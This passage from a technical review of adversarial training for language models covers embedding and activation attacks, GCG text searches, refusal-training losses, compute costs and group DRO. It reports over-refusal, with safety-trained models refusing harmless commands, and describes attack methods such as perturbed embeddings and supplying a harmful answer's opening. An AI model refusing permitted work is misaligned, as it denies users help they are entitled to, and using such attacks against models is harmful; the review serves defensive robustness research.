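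A KL penalty can turn the circle into an inward spiral. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and the steps are small, a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ shrinks a small deviation by more than 99% in one circuit, compared with only about 6% at $\beta = 0.001$.

Nash-MD, the algorithm introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trains the model against a mixture of its current and original versions. Zhou and colleagues compare its guarantees with those of other methods, including extragradient, for the game with a KL penalty. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $T$ the number of updates:

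| Method | What converges | Guaranteed rate, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | Only the average of all past models | $1/T$ |
| Nash-MD | The final model | $1/T$, or $(1-\eta\beta)^T$ plus an error of about $\eta/\beta$ |
| Extragradient | The final model | $(1-\eta\beta)^T$ |

Convergence can be slow if the penalty is weak, even with a guarantee for the final model. When $\eta\beta = 0.001$, the extragradient bound takes about 6,900 updates to shrink by a factor of 1,000. These proofs also assume a separate parameter for every possible answer, which language models don't have.

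No published language model run appears to have cycled through a series of strategies and returned to the first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* tested its methods on summarising text, and Zhou and colleagues compared trained models by their win rates. Neither result shows a model cycling. The opposed incentives in zero-sum play between language models could cause instability, but the evidence is still theoretical.

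Playing each checkpoint against many earlier ones can reveal a cycle, because a cycling model would beat its recent versions but lose to some older ones. SPIRAL's win rates of 51–52% against a copy from 16 steps earlier are consistent with either slow improvement or a slow cycle. Its rising benchmark scores suggest improvement, but only games against much older copies would show whether it had also lost the ability to beat them.

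## Does training on worst-case inputs destabilise larger language models?

No published experiment appears to show that training on worst-case inputs becomes less stable as language models grow. Researchers have trained models of up to 14 billion parameters this way, and most of the runs they describe finished normally. The more common problem is that training works as designed but leaves a model that refuses harmless requests or writes worse answers. Training did fail with a few settings, but researchers mention these failures only in a sentence or two and don't show the runs.

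### How the attack works

The most direct way to alter a text in adversarial training is to change its words, which requires searching through an enormous number of token combinations. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known attack, uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, then tests hundreds of candidates at each step.

It is much cheaper to alter the numbers that represent the words. A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The attacker adds a small vector $\delta$ to each embedding, whose length can't exceed a fixed radius $\epsilon$. Gradients pass through embeddings, so the attacker can improve $\delta$ in small steps:

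$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's objective, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ shortens $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. Suppose $\delta$ starts at zero, $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.3$, and $g$ is always (0.6, 0.8). The first step gives (0.18, 0.24). The second gives (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6, so the attacker shortens it to (0.3, 0.4). This procedure is called projected gradient descent, even when the attacker uses it to increase the objective.

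Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same to activations, the vectors the model computes in its later layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose activations because they represent more abstract features than embeddings do. They hoped that training against attacks on activations would remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly.

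This kind of attacker keeps no parameters from one batch to the next. If it always found the worst perturbation, training would be gradient descent on the model's worst-case loss, without the cycling between two players that occurs in the game $xy$. In practice the search takes about ten steps and finds only an approximate worst case, so stability isn't guaranteed.

### What DeBERTa reported in 2020

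The first embedding attacks on pretrained language models were meant to raise ordinary test scores, not to make the models resist attackers. Of three methods from 2020, FreeLB trains on every intermediate perturbation in the search for the worst case, SMART keeps the model's output smooth around each input, and ALUM also perturbs word embeddings.

The gains from adversarial training varied by task. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT five times with each method. Its average score on five tasks was 56.3 with ordinary training, 56.4 with FreeLB, 56.2 with SMART and 55.5 with plain adversarial training. Plain adversarial training raised the score on MultiNLI by 0.9 points but lowered it by 3.4 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Scores on most tasks, including these two, varied little between runs, so the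 drop on HellaSwag was consistent and not a sign of erratic training.

The claim that model size destabilises training on worst-case inputs comes from *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a family of text encoders. The paper states that the lengths of embedding vectors vary between words and models, and that the variance is larger in models with billions of parameters, "leading to some instability of adversarial training".

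A perturbation of length 0.1 changes an embedding of length 1 by 10%, but an embedding of length 0.2 by 50%. With a single perturbation radius for all words, some words would barely change while others became unrecognisable. Scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT) addresses this by normalising the embeddings before perturbing them. If every vector had length 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 would always be a 10% change.

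He et al. state this problem but don't demonstrate it. Their account of SiFT includes no unstable runs, no measurements of embedding lengths and no comparison between model sizes. They report that normalising helped more in larger DeBERTa models, but also that they used SiFT only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, for the SuperGLUE language tests, and left a fuller study to future work. That model trained successfully and averaged 89.9, compared with a human score of 89.8. DeBERTa is also an encoder, so even a demonstrated instability would be only indirect evidence about decoder models.

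### Objectives that can overshoot

Today's methods mostly train chat models to refuse harmful requests under attack. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat{y}$, and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attacker perturbs the request's embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely, and the model minimises

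$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta)$$

The left term makes the refusal more likely, and the right term makes the harmful answer less likely. The model also trains on seven ordinary conversations for every harmful example.

The term for the harmful answer has no minimum, because $\log p$ keeps falling as $p$ approaches zero. For a one-token answer, its slope with respect to the token's raw score is $1 - p$, which is 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001. Training therefore keeps pushing that score down at almost full strength after the model has learned to avoid the answer. Xhonneux and colleagues found in early experiments that this term tended to dominate, and that models generally stopped answering harmless requests when training reduced it too far. They limited the problem by cutting off both terms at set thresholds.

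An alternative is to minimise $-\log(1 - p)$, whose slope is $p$ and so approaches zero as the harmful answer becomes unlikely. The team couldn't find a setting that made a model both robust and reasonably useful with this loss, although it sounds safer.

Their preference version, CAPO, sets a finite target instead. Let $h$ be how much more the attacked model favours the safe answer over the harmful one, in log-probability, than the original model does without an attack. CAPO minimises

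$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ the target is 2, so the model is trained to favour the safe answer about 7.4 times as strongly as before. Going beyond the target raises the loss, so CAPO doesn't need to train on ordinary conversations to keep the model from changing too much.

### Settings that failed

Xhonneux and colleagues explicitly report one case of instability. Training with DPO, a related preference loss, became unstable when they attacked the frozen original model as well as the one being trained. They suggest that the original model's unattacked probabilities are a good guide to how likely the safe answer should be. Attacking the original model also makes the target depend on a perturbation that changes throughout training. They fixed the problem by leaving the original model unattacked.

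Sheshadri and colleagues also found that training was unstable when they combined LAT with R2D2, an older method that trains on GCG attacks. They report this in a footnote and leave the combination to future work. They found that mixing in ordinary conversations, or adding a KL penalty on harmless requests, can stabilise LAT and reduce its side effects.

The most direct hint of a size effect comes from He, Lin and colleagues' *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026). They trained three language models to classify text, for example by labelling film reviews as positive or negative. For R2D2, they used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 8 on the models with 1.4 and three billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, they cut these to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and 4 "to prevent clean-accuracy collapse". With the lower settings, its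 clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) was 100% on the film reviews.

They don't report the collapsed run, so it's unclear how far accuracy fell or whether the attacks caused it. Before adversarial training, they had fine-tuned all three models at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Twice that rate may have been too high for the largest model even without attacks, and a run at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with no attacks would have tested this.

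The collapse also involved altered tokens, not altered embeddings or activations. On the same model and task, clean accuracy was 98% with no defence, 98% with CAT and 95% with LAT. But the LAT run used half the learning rate of the smaller models' runs, so this result doesn't rule out instability at the higher rate.

Another run may have failed without anyone describing it as unstable. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of the two-billion-parameter Gemma with different radii and values of $\beta$. At the smallest radius discussed in the appendix, the model scored zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing would score about 25%. The results were clearly sensitive to these settings, but it is hard to tell what went wrong or in which direction the effect runs, because the main text associates larger radii with less useful models, while in the appendix MMLU scores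 rise with the radius.

Other runs were noisy but didn't fail. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which gives extra weight to the adversarial examples with the highest loss. On Mistral 7B, the loss spiked occasionally but fell overall. Training against a crude attack doesn't seem to destabilise the model either. When Xhonneux and colleagues cut the attack's search from ten steps to one on Gemma, CAPO still reduced the success rate of GCG attacks by 62.5 points and lowered the MMLU score by only 2.5 points.

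### Stable training, less useful models

A training run can minimise its objective smoothly and still produce a poor model. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, such as "Tell me how to build a bomb", so a model can learn to refuse commands in general. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions.

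To measure this, they wrote 40 harmless commands and counted how many each model answered. These are the scores before and after training:

| Model | Training | Successful GCG attacks | Harmless commands answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 70% → 5% | 100% → 100% | 38.9 → 38.3 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 100% → 100% | 38.9 → 37.5 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | CAT | 25% → 5% | 97.5% → 65% | 69.4 → 67.3 |
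| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | CAPO | 25% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% | 69.4 → 67.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 97.5% → 95% | 43.2 → 43.0 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 100% → 100% | 54.3 → 50.7 |

The damage to Phi-3-mini barely shows in its MMLU score, partly because the standard test leaves out the chat formatting that triggers refusals. The R2D2 model scored 61.7 on MMLU but answered only 42.5% of the harmless commands.

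The team also fine-tuned Phi-3-mini with CAPO's loss but no attacks. Its MMLU score fell by 4.1 points, compared with 2.2 points when they included attacks. At least for this model, the attacks don't explain the lost knowledge.

LAT had smaller side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with refusal training that used no attacks, repeating each with three seeds on Llama 3 8B. The LAT runs also included attacks on embeddings:

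| | Original model | Refusal training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful GCG attacks | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

The standard error on MMLU was 0.9 points with LAT and less than 0.1 without it. LAT therefore made the scores more variable, but the variation was small, and none of the three runs appears to have collapsed.

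Concentrating on the hardest attacks can make refusals much worse. With WARDEN, the strength of the reweighting is either learned gradually or recalculated at every step. The attack figures below average four kinds of attack:

| Model and training | Successful attacks | Harmless commands answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 97.5% | 58.2 |
| With WARDEN, learned | 19.8% | 55% | 56.4 |
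| With WARDEN, recalculated | 12.1% | 47.5% | 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% | 100% | 64.2 |
| With WARDEN, learned | 0% | 65% | 63.6 |
| With WARDEN, recalculated | 4.5% | 100% | 64.0 |

On Llama 2 7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO increased the share of harmless commands answered from 85% to 97.5%. WARDEN's benefit depends on how far it can shift weight towards hard examples. On Mistral 7B, a moderate limit on this shift gave the lowest attack success, and looser limits made the model less robust.

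The objective can also leave a model unsafe even when training succeeds. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) points out that training on a fixed refusal mainly teaches the model how to begin its answer. Suppose an attacked model begins to comply in only 1 of 1,000 answers. Its overall refusal rate would differ by at most 0.1 percentage points depending on whether it always or never corrects itself after such an opening. The training loss can be identical in both cases, because it doesn't measure what the model does after a compliant opening. If an attacker can supply that opening, however, the model's safety depends on whether it corrects itself.

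Their alternative trains the attacked model on its own answers. At each token, the model learns to match the predictions of a frozen copy given the same request without the attack. In tests that included the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this reduced attack success with little loss of multiple-choice accuracy. But the model still refused too many harmless requests, despite a training term meant to preserve its behaviour on ordinary prompts.

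### Does size make the problem worse?

The loss of usefulness varies more between models of the same size than between sizes. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with CAT and with their own variant, ER-CAT. They measured quality by how often a language model judge preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model:

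| Model | Successful GCG attacks, before → after CAT | Win rate before | After CAT | After ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |

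CAT lowered the scores of the seven-billion-parameter models by 14 to 75 points, and Gemma's loss of 22 points falls within that range. Mistral's drop is large enough that it could count as a collapse, but we can't tell from the final scores whether its quality fell suddenly during training or declined steadily as it learned to refuse.

ER-CAT comes from a theoretical analysis of why embedding attacks protect against altered text. Fu and Wang proved an upper limit on the error of a simplified transformer under attack. Apart from a constant, the limit is proportional to

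$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the training radius and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. If the smallest singular value is 1 and the matrix stays fixed, raising the radius from 0 to 1 halves this fraction. Very uneven singular values make it larger, so ER-CAT adds a penalty on their variance.

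This resembles DeBERTa's concern about uneven embeddings, but that concern was about their lengths, not their singular values. If every token had the same embedding, for example, all the lengths would be equal but only one singular value would be above zero. The proof applies to the solution that training reaches under idealised conditions, so it doesn't show whether real training is stable. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the penalty either, because the adversarial loss had a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. That difference alone could explain some of the improvement on Vicuna and Mistral.

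Individual results may also be unreliable. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested a publicly released version of Llama 3 8B trained with CAT. It answered 85% of harmless commands, and 2.5% of GCG attacks succeeded. When they retrained the model with public code, it answered all the harmless commands, but 22.5% of GCG attacks succeeded. The two versions may have used different settings, and each test had only 40 prompts, but readers could easily mistake a gap this large for an effect of model size.

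Another weakness of the comparison across sizes is that the larger models faced weaker attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues used the same learning rate for CAT on all their models, from two to seven billion parameters, which suggests that the larger ones weren't especially fragile. But the attack radius, relative to the average embedding length, was 0.05 to 0.075 for the seven-billion-parameter models and at least 0.1 for the smaller ones. Scaling the radius by the average also doesn't correct for differences in embedding length between words, the problem SiFT was meant to solve. Testing DeBERTa's claim would require training several sizes of one model family at the same relative radius, with and without normalised embeddings.

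## How much compute does the inner maximisation add?

The added compute depends mostly on the type of adversary. A worst-case weighting of the data adds less than 5% to training time. A ten-step attack on embeddings multiplies training compute by about eight, and a search for worst-case text can multiply it by more than 100.

If developers use less compute for the inner maximisation, the adversary may be too weak, which has made robustness collapse suddenly in image classifiers.

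### Attacks on embeddings and activations

Researchers usually measure training cost in arithmetic operations. He and colleagues, in their work on cheaper adversarial training for text classifiers, use a standard approximation for a model with $N$ parameters that processes $D$ tokens:

| Part of the calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Forward pass, which makes the predictions | $2ND$ |
| Backward pass, gradients for the inputs of each layer | $2ND$ |
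| Backward pass, gradients for the weights | $2ND$ |

An ordinary update needs all three parts, for a total of $6ND$. An inner step changes the perturbation but not the weights, so it skips the last part and costs $4ND$. With $K$ inner steps before each update, the total is

$$6ND + 4KND = 6ND\left(1 + \frac{2K}{3}\right)$$

Training with ten steps therefore takes about 7.7 times as much compute. *Fast is better than free* (2020) gives a simpler rule, that training with ten steps is typically ten times slower, but this assumes every gradient calculation takes the same amount of compute.

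Suppose a developer pretrains an eight-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens. Ordinary training takes $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and attacking every token with ten inner steps raises this to $3.7 \times 10^{23}$. On chips that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, training goes from about 33,000 chip-hours to 256,000.

Attacking only the last 1% of the tokens would add 6.7% to the pretraining compute. Fine-tuning takes even less. CAT, the embedding method described earlier, trains on at most 13 million tokens. Even with ten inner steps on all of them, fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model would take only about 0.01% of the pretraining compute in this example. CAT also attacks only one example in eight, which reduces the average compute for the inner steps to about $5ND$.

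The inner steps increase compute by a larger factor when training a small adapter on a frozen model. This skips most of the weight gradients, so an ordinary update takes about $4ND$ operations. Adding ten inner steps multiplies that by 11, although the total is slightly lower than when training all the weights.

### "Free" adversarial training

An ordinary backward pass can also produce the gradient for the input with almost no extra compute, because the gradients for the input and the weights share most of their calculation. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used this to train image classifiers. Their method trains on the same batch several times in a row. Each backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation, and the next repeat starts from the new perturbation.

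To keep total compute the same, developers make fewer passes through the dataset. *SORA* (2026), for example, tests the method with eight repeats of each batch over 10 epochs, which takes as many updates as 80 ordinary epochs. On two datasets of small photographs, Shafahi and colleagues matched the robustness of multi-step training with negligible extra compute. Their method was 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods.

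The method is a poor fit for language model pretraining. With a fixed compute budget, repeating each batch eight times would cut the one trillion tokens in the example to 125 billion distinct tokens. Image classifiers lose less because they already train on the same images many times. Fine-tuning a language model for several epochs on a small dataset is closer to the image case, and FreeLB shares gradients in a similar way when fine-tuning small language models.

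Reusing gradients can also cause instability. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that naive gradient reuse made image training unstable. The paper's suspected cause is that the attack and the weight update used different statistics for batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the whole batch. Most language models normalise each token separately, so this particular problem shouldn't affect them.

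### Sharpness-aware minimisation

In sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the opponent changes the model's own weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} \; L(\theta + v)$$

Here $v$ is the change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. SAM takes one step uphill, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This requires two full gradient calculations, so it uses $12ND$ FLOPs, twice as many as ordinary training.

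The objective favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. At a minimum with curvature $h$, a change of size $\rho$ raises the loss by $h\rho^2/2$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the loss rises by 0.125 if the curvature is 100 but by only 0.00125 if it is 1.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether flatter minima help language models keep their abilities during later fine-tuning. In a 60-million-parameter model, using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) only for the last 10% of pretraining kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the compute.

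They then took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already trained on four trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, with and without SAM. The extra gradient calculations added only about 1.2% to the model's total training compute. The average benchmark score was 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without it, so the inner maximisation doesn't seem to have disrupted training. SAM reduced the loss of ability from later fine-tuning by 22% to 35% on three datasets, but didn't help on a fourth, about music. It reduced the loss from compressing the weights to four bits by 40%.

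SAM may not be worth the extra compute even when it works. In the smaller models, a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final phase of learning rate decay gave similar benefits without the inner maximisation. Another option is to make the inner maximisation use less compute. *EMASAM* (2026) does this by perturbing the weights away from their own moving average, which removes the second backward pass, and reports better test accuracy than the methods it was compared with.

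### Searching over text

Searches over text are much more expensive. R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, takes five search steps per attacked example. Each step needs one backward pass and 513 forward passes, nearly all of them to test candidate tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues compared this with the ten-step embedding attacks in their own methods, CAT and CAPO:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
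| Passes to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Examples attacked during training | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Total passes, including weight updates | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |
| Seconds per weight update on one A100 chip | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

One R2D2 attack takes 128.5 times as many passes as an embedding attack. Over the whole of training, Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 takes 299 times as many passes as CAPO, and their counts imply about 708 times as many as CAT. R2D2 also attacks more examples, which accounts for some of the difference. At the measured speeds, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days on one chip, and CAPO's 360 updates would take 19 minutes.

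Reusing attacks narrows the gap. He and colleagues ran a version of R2D2 that attacks 200 examples per round, adds them to a pool, and trains on the pool for 200 updates. Dividing their operation counts by the cost of an ordinary update gives these multiples:

| Model | LAT, 8 inner steps | CAT, 10 inner steps | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 7.1 | 8.0 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 35 |
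| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 163 |

The inner steps take about two-thirds of the operations in LAT, which attacks activations. In R2D2, the search takes almost all of the operations and weight updates take less than 3%, so more efficient updates would barely reduce the total. Part of the jump for Llama comes from its batch size rather than its model size, because He and colleagues halved the batch, which spread each round's search over half as many training examples.

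A search that uses more compute doesn't always give a more robust model. On film reviews, GCG attacks on Llama succeeded 58% of the time after R2D2 and 2% after LAT. When the task was to decide whether two short strings match, attacks on Pythia succeeded 4% of the time after R2D2 and 88% after LAT. The prompts in that task have only 12 to 20 tokens, so adding ten adversarial tokens changes them far more than it changes a film review.

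### How the cost grows with model size

Larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training but more compute in total. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues found this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), where they trained classifiers against the GCG attack. The classifiers were built from Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to seven billion. If a model ten times as large needed half as many rounds, for example, it would still take five times as much compute to train.

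Defending a larger model should take a smaller fraction of its pretraining compute, because larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute and the compute per adversarial round both grow in proportion to model size.

On spam detection, Howe and colleagues spent only 0.001% of each Pythia model's pretraining compute on adversarial training. This reduced an attack's success rate from about 50% to less than 10%. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or rose during training, so there is no sign in these runs that model size made training unstable.

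Attackers still had the advantage at every model size tested. When the defender doubled the compute spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the compute. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, but this extrapolates beyond the models they trained.

### Reweighting the data

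An inner maximisation over data weights adds very little compute because it uses losses that training already calculates. On MultiNLI, the maximisation in group DRO only updates six group weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that the run time differed from that of ordinary training by less than 5% for the same number of epochs.

Comparing the model with a reference model costs more. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, kept this affordable by using group DRO on a small model to choose the data mixture for a large one. They trained two models of 280 million parameters, a reference and a proxy, at 8% of the compute of the eight-billion-parameter main run. The formulas above give almost the same figure. Training the two small models costs $6ND$ each, and running the reference on the proxy's data costs another $2ND$:

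$$\frac{(6 + 6 + 2) \times 0.28}{6 \times 8} \approx 8.2\%$$

Doing all of this at full size would take $14ND$ FLOPs, 2.3 times as much as ordinary training. With the new mixture from the small models, the main model reached the ordinary run's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Stopping there would cut total compute by more than half, even including the two small models.

### Training a second model

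The cost of a second model depends on whether it only scores text or also writes it. Consider a student and a discriminator with $N$ parameters each, trained as in GAD, where the student writes eight answers for every teacher answer. If all the answers have the same length, the approximate cost per token of student text is:

| Work | Frozen discriminator | Learning discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | $2N$ | $2N$ |
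| Running the reference model for the KL penalty | $2N$ | $2N$ |
| Scoring the answer | $2N$ | $2N$ |
| Updating the student | $6N$ | $6N$ |
| Updating the discriminator | 0 | $6.75N$ |
| Total | $12N$ | $18.75N$ |

Updating the discriminator adds $6N$ operations for the student's answer and $0.75N$ for its share of the teacher's, an increase of about 56%. The running time should increase by a smaller percentage, because generating text one token at a time is slow and the discriminator doesn't generate any.

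Most of GAD's compute goes to reinforcement learning rather than to training the discriminator. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answer takes $6N$ FLOPs per token. Generating eight student answers and learning from them takes 16 times as much compute if the discriminator is frozen, and 25 times as much if it is trained too.

An opponent that writes its own text, such as an attacker or a critic that reasons before judging, has to generate text and update its weights just as the main model does. If the two models are the same size and write about the same amount, the opponent roughly doubles the compute. Self-play with shared weights largely avoids this, because the text from both roles trains the same model.

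A second model can also require a lot of memory. Training with Adam commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages, compared with two bytes for a frozen model. An eight-billion-parameter discriminator would need about 128 gigabytes if trained and 16 if frozen, before counting activations. Sharing weights or training only an adapter removes most of the difference.

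### When a cheap opponent is too weak

Taking fewer inner steps saves compute. A single step adds $4ND$, so training takes only 1.7 times the usual compute. In image classifiers, however, one-step training can suddenly stop working, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

In a typical case from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), an image classifier's accuracy against ten-step attacks suddenly dropped around epoch 13 of training on one-step attacks. Its accuracy against one-step attacks jumped at the same moment, so anyone tracking only that accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

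*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the failure to the model learning to make its gradient misleading. Suppose the loss under a perturbation $\delta$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ is

$$L(\delta) = 1 + \sin\left(\frac{\pi\delta}{\epsilon}\right)$$

The slope at zero is positive, so a one-step attack moves to $\delta = \epsilon$, where the loss is 1, the same as with no attack. The worst case is a loss of 2 at $\delta = \epsilon/2$, which an attack with steps of $\epsilon/4$ would reach in two steps.

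Starting the attack from a large random perturbation can prevent collapse, but not always. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained an image classifier this way with three random seeds, and one run still collapsed. The other two reached about 49% accuracy against a strong set of attacks. One successful run is thus weak evidence that a one-step method is safe.

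Reusing an old perturbation is another way to save steps. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains an interpretability method against an opponent that tries to raise its error. The opponent keeps one set of perturbations throughout training and improves it with three steps per batch. The paper warns that this opponent could get stuck and become useless, although that did not happen, so the final evaluation uses new perturbations and more steps as a precaution.

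Language models do suffer from weak opponents, but the known cases look like poor protection and not sudden collapse. He and colleagues saved compute by calculating attacks on a pruned copy of Pythia 1.4B, with some of its internal neurons removed, and then training the full model on those attacks. Before this training, GCG succeeded 97% of the time. Afterwards, the results were:

| Neurons removed from the attacker's copy | Successful GCG attacks after training |
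|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 75% | 95% |

Removing a quarter of the neurons cut the compute by about 20% and did little harm. Removing half left the model almost undefended, although it still classified 97% of ordinary reviews correctly. Howe and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they trained on random tokens instead of GCG attacks. GCG's success rate against small models fell only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

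The only direct test of one-step attacks here is the Gemma 2B run by Xhonneux and colleagues, in which one-step CAPO protected against GCG at least as well as ten-step CAPO. GCG is a much stronger attack than the one used in training, so it should have exposed any catastrophic overfitting. But the run may have been too short for overfitting to develop. If it used the same settings as the ten-step run, it trained on about 23,000 attacked examples, while the image classifier that failed at epoch 13 had already trained on about 650,000.

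A method that needs a lot of compute can also look unstable because researchers tune it less thoroughly. He and colleagues chose the number of R2D2 rounds for each model to fit their compute budget, and Xhonneux and colleagues say that a more thorough search of settings might have improved their results. Developers who use a low-compute opponent can at least check it by running a multi-step attack on held-out examples every few hundred updates, which takes far less compute than running ten inner steps on every batch.

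## Why does group DRO need strong regularisation, and does the reason hold for language models?

Group DRO needs strong regularisation when a model can fit every training example almost perfectly. The loss is then near zero on every group, so minimising the worst-group loss gives the same solution as minimising the average loss. The remaining errors appear only on new data, so the problem is poor generalisation rather than oscillation during training.

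The reason doesn't apply to ordinary pretraining, where the loss stays well above zero, but it could apply to fine-tuning for several epochs on a small dataset. Only one study of text-generating models appears to have varied the regularisation, and its result is hard to interpret.

### The zero-loss argument

Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever predefined group the model handles worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

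Here $L_g$ is the mean training loss on group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The two forms are equal because the weighted loss is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. If three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, no weighting can give more than 0.9. In practice, the weights shift gradually towards groups with high losses.

Average-loss training minimises $\sum_g p_g L_g$ instead, where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data. Losses can't be negative, so if the average loss is $\varepsilon$, no group's loss can exceed $\varepsilon / p_g$. The smallest group in MultiNLI makes up 0.74% of the examples, so an average training loss of 0.0001 limits that group's loss to about 0.014. If the average loss is zero, every group's loss is zero, and the choice of weights makes no difference.

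Sagawa and colleagues argue that group DRO does little for large networks with standard settings because these networks can memorise the few examples in a small group without learning anything that works on new ones. Methods that damp rotation between two players, such as extragradient, wouldn't fix this, because training has already minimised the objective.

### What regularisation changed

Besides MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues used two image datasets. Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land. The CelebA task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The team fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the images and BERT on MultiNLI.

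They tried two ways to stop the models from fitting the training data perfectly. One was a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on the size of the weights, with $\lambda$ raised from the usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one epoch instead of 300 on Waterbirds or 50 on CelebA, and after three epochs instead of 20 on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy in training and on the test set:

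| Dataset and regularisation | Average-loss training: train → test | Group DRO: train → test |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100% → 60.0% | 100% → 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 35.7% → 21.3% | 97.5% → 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% → 6.7% | 74.2% → 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% → 41.1% | 100% → 41.1% |
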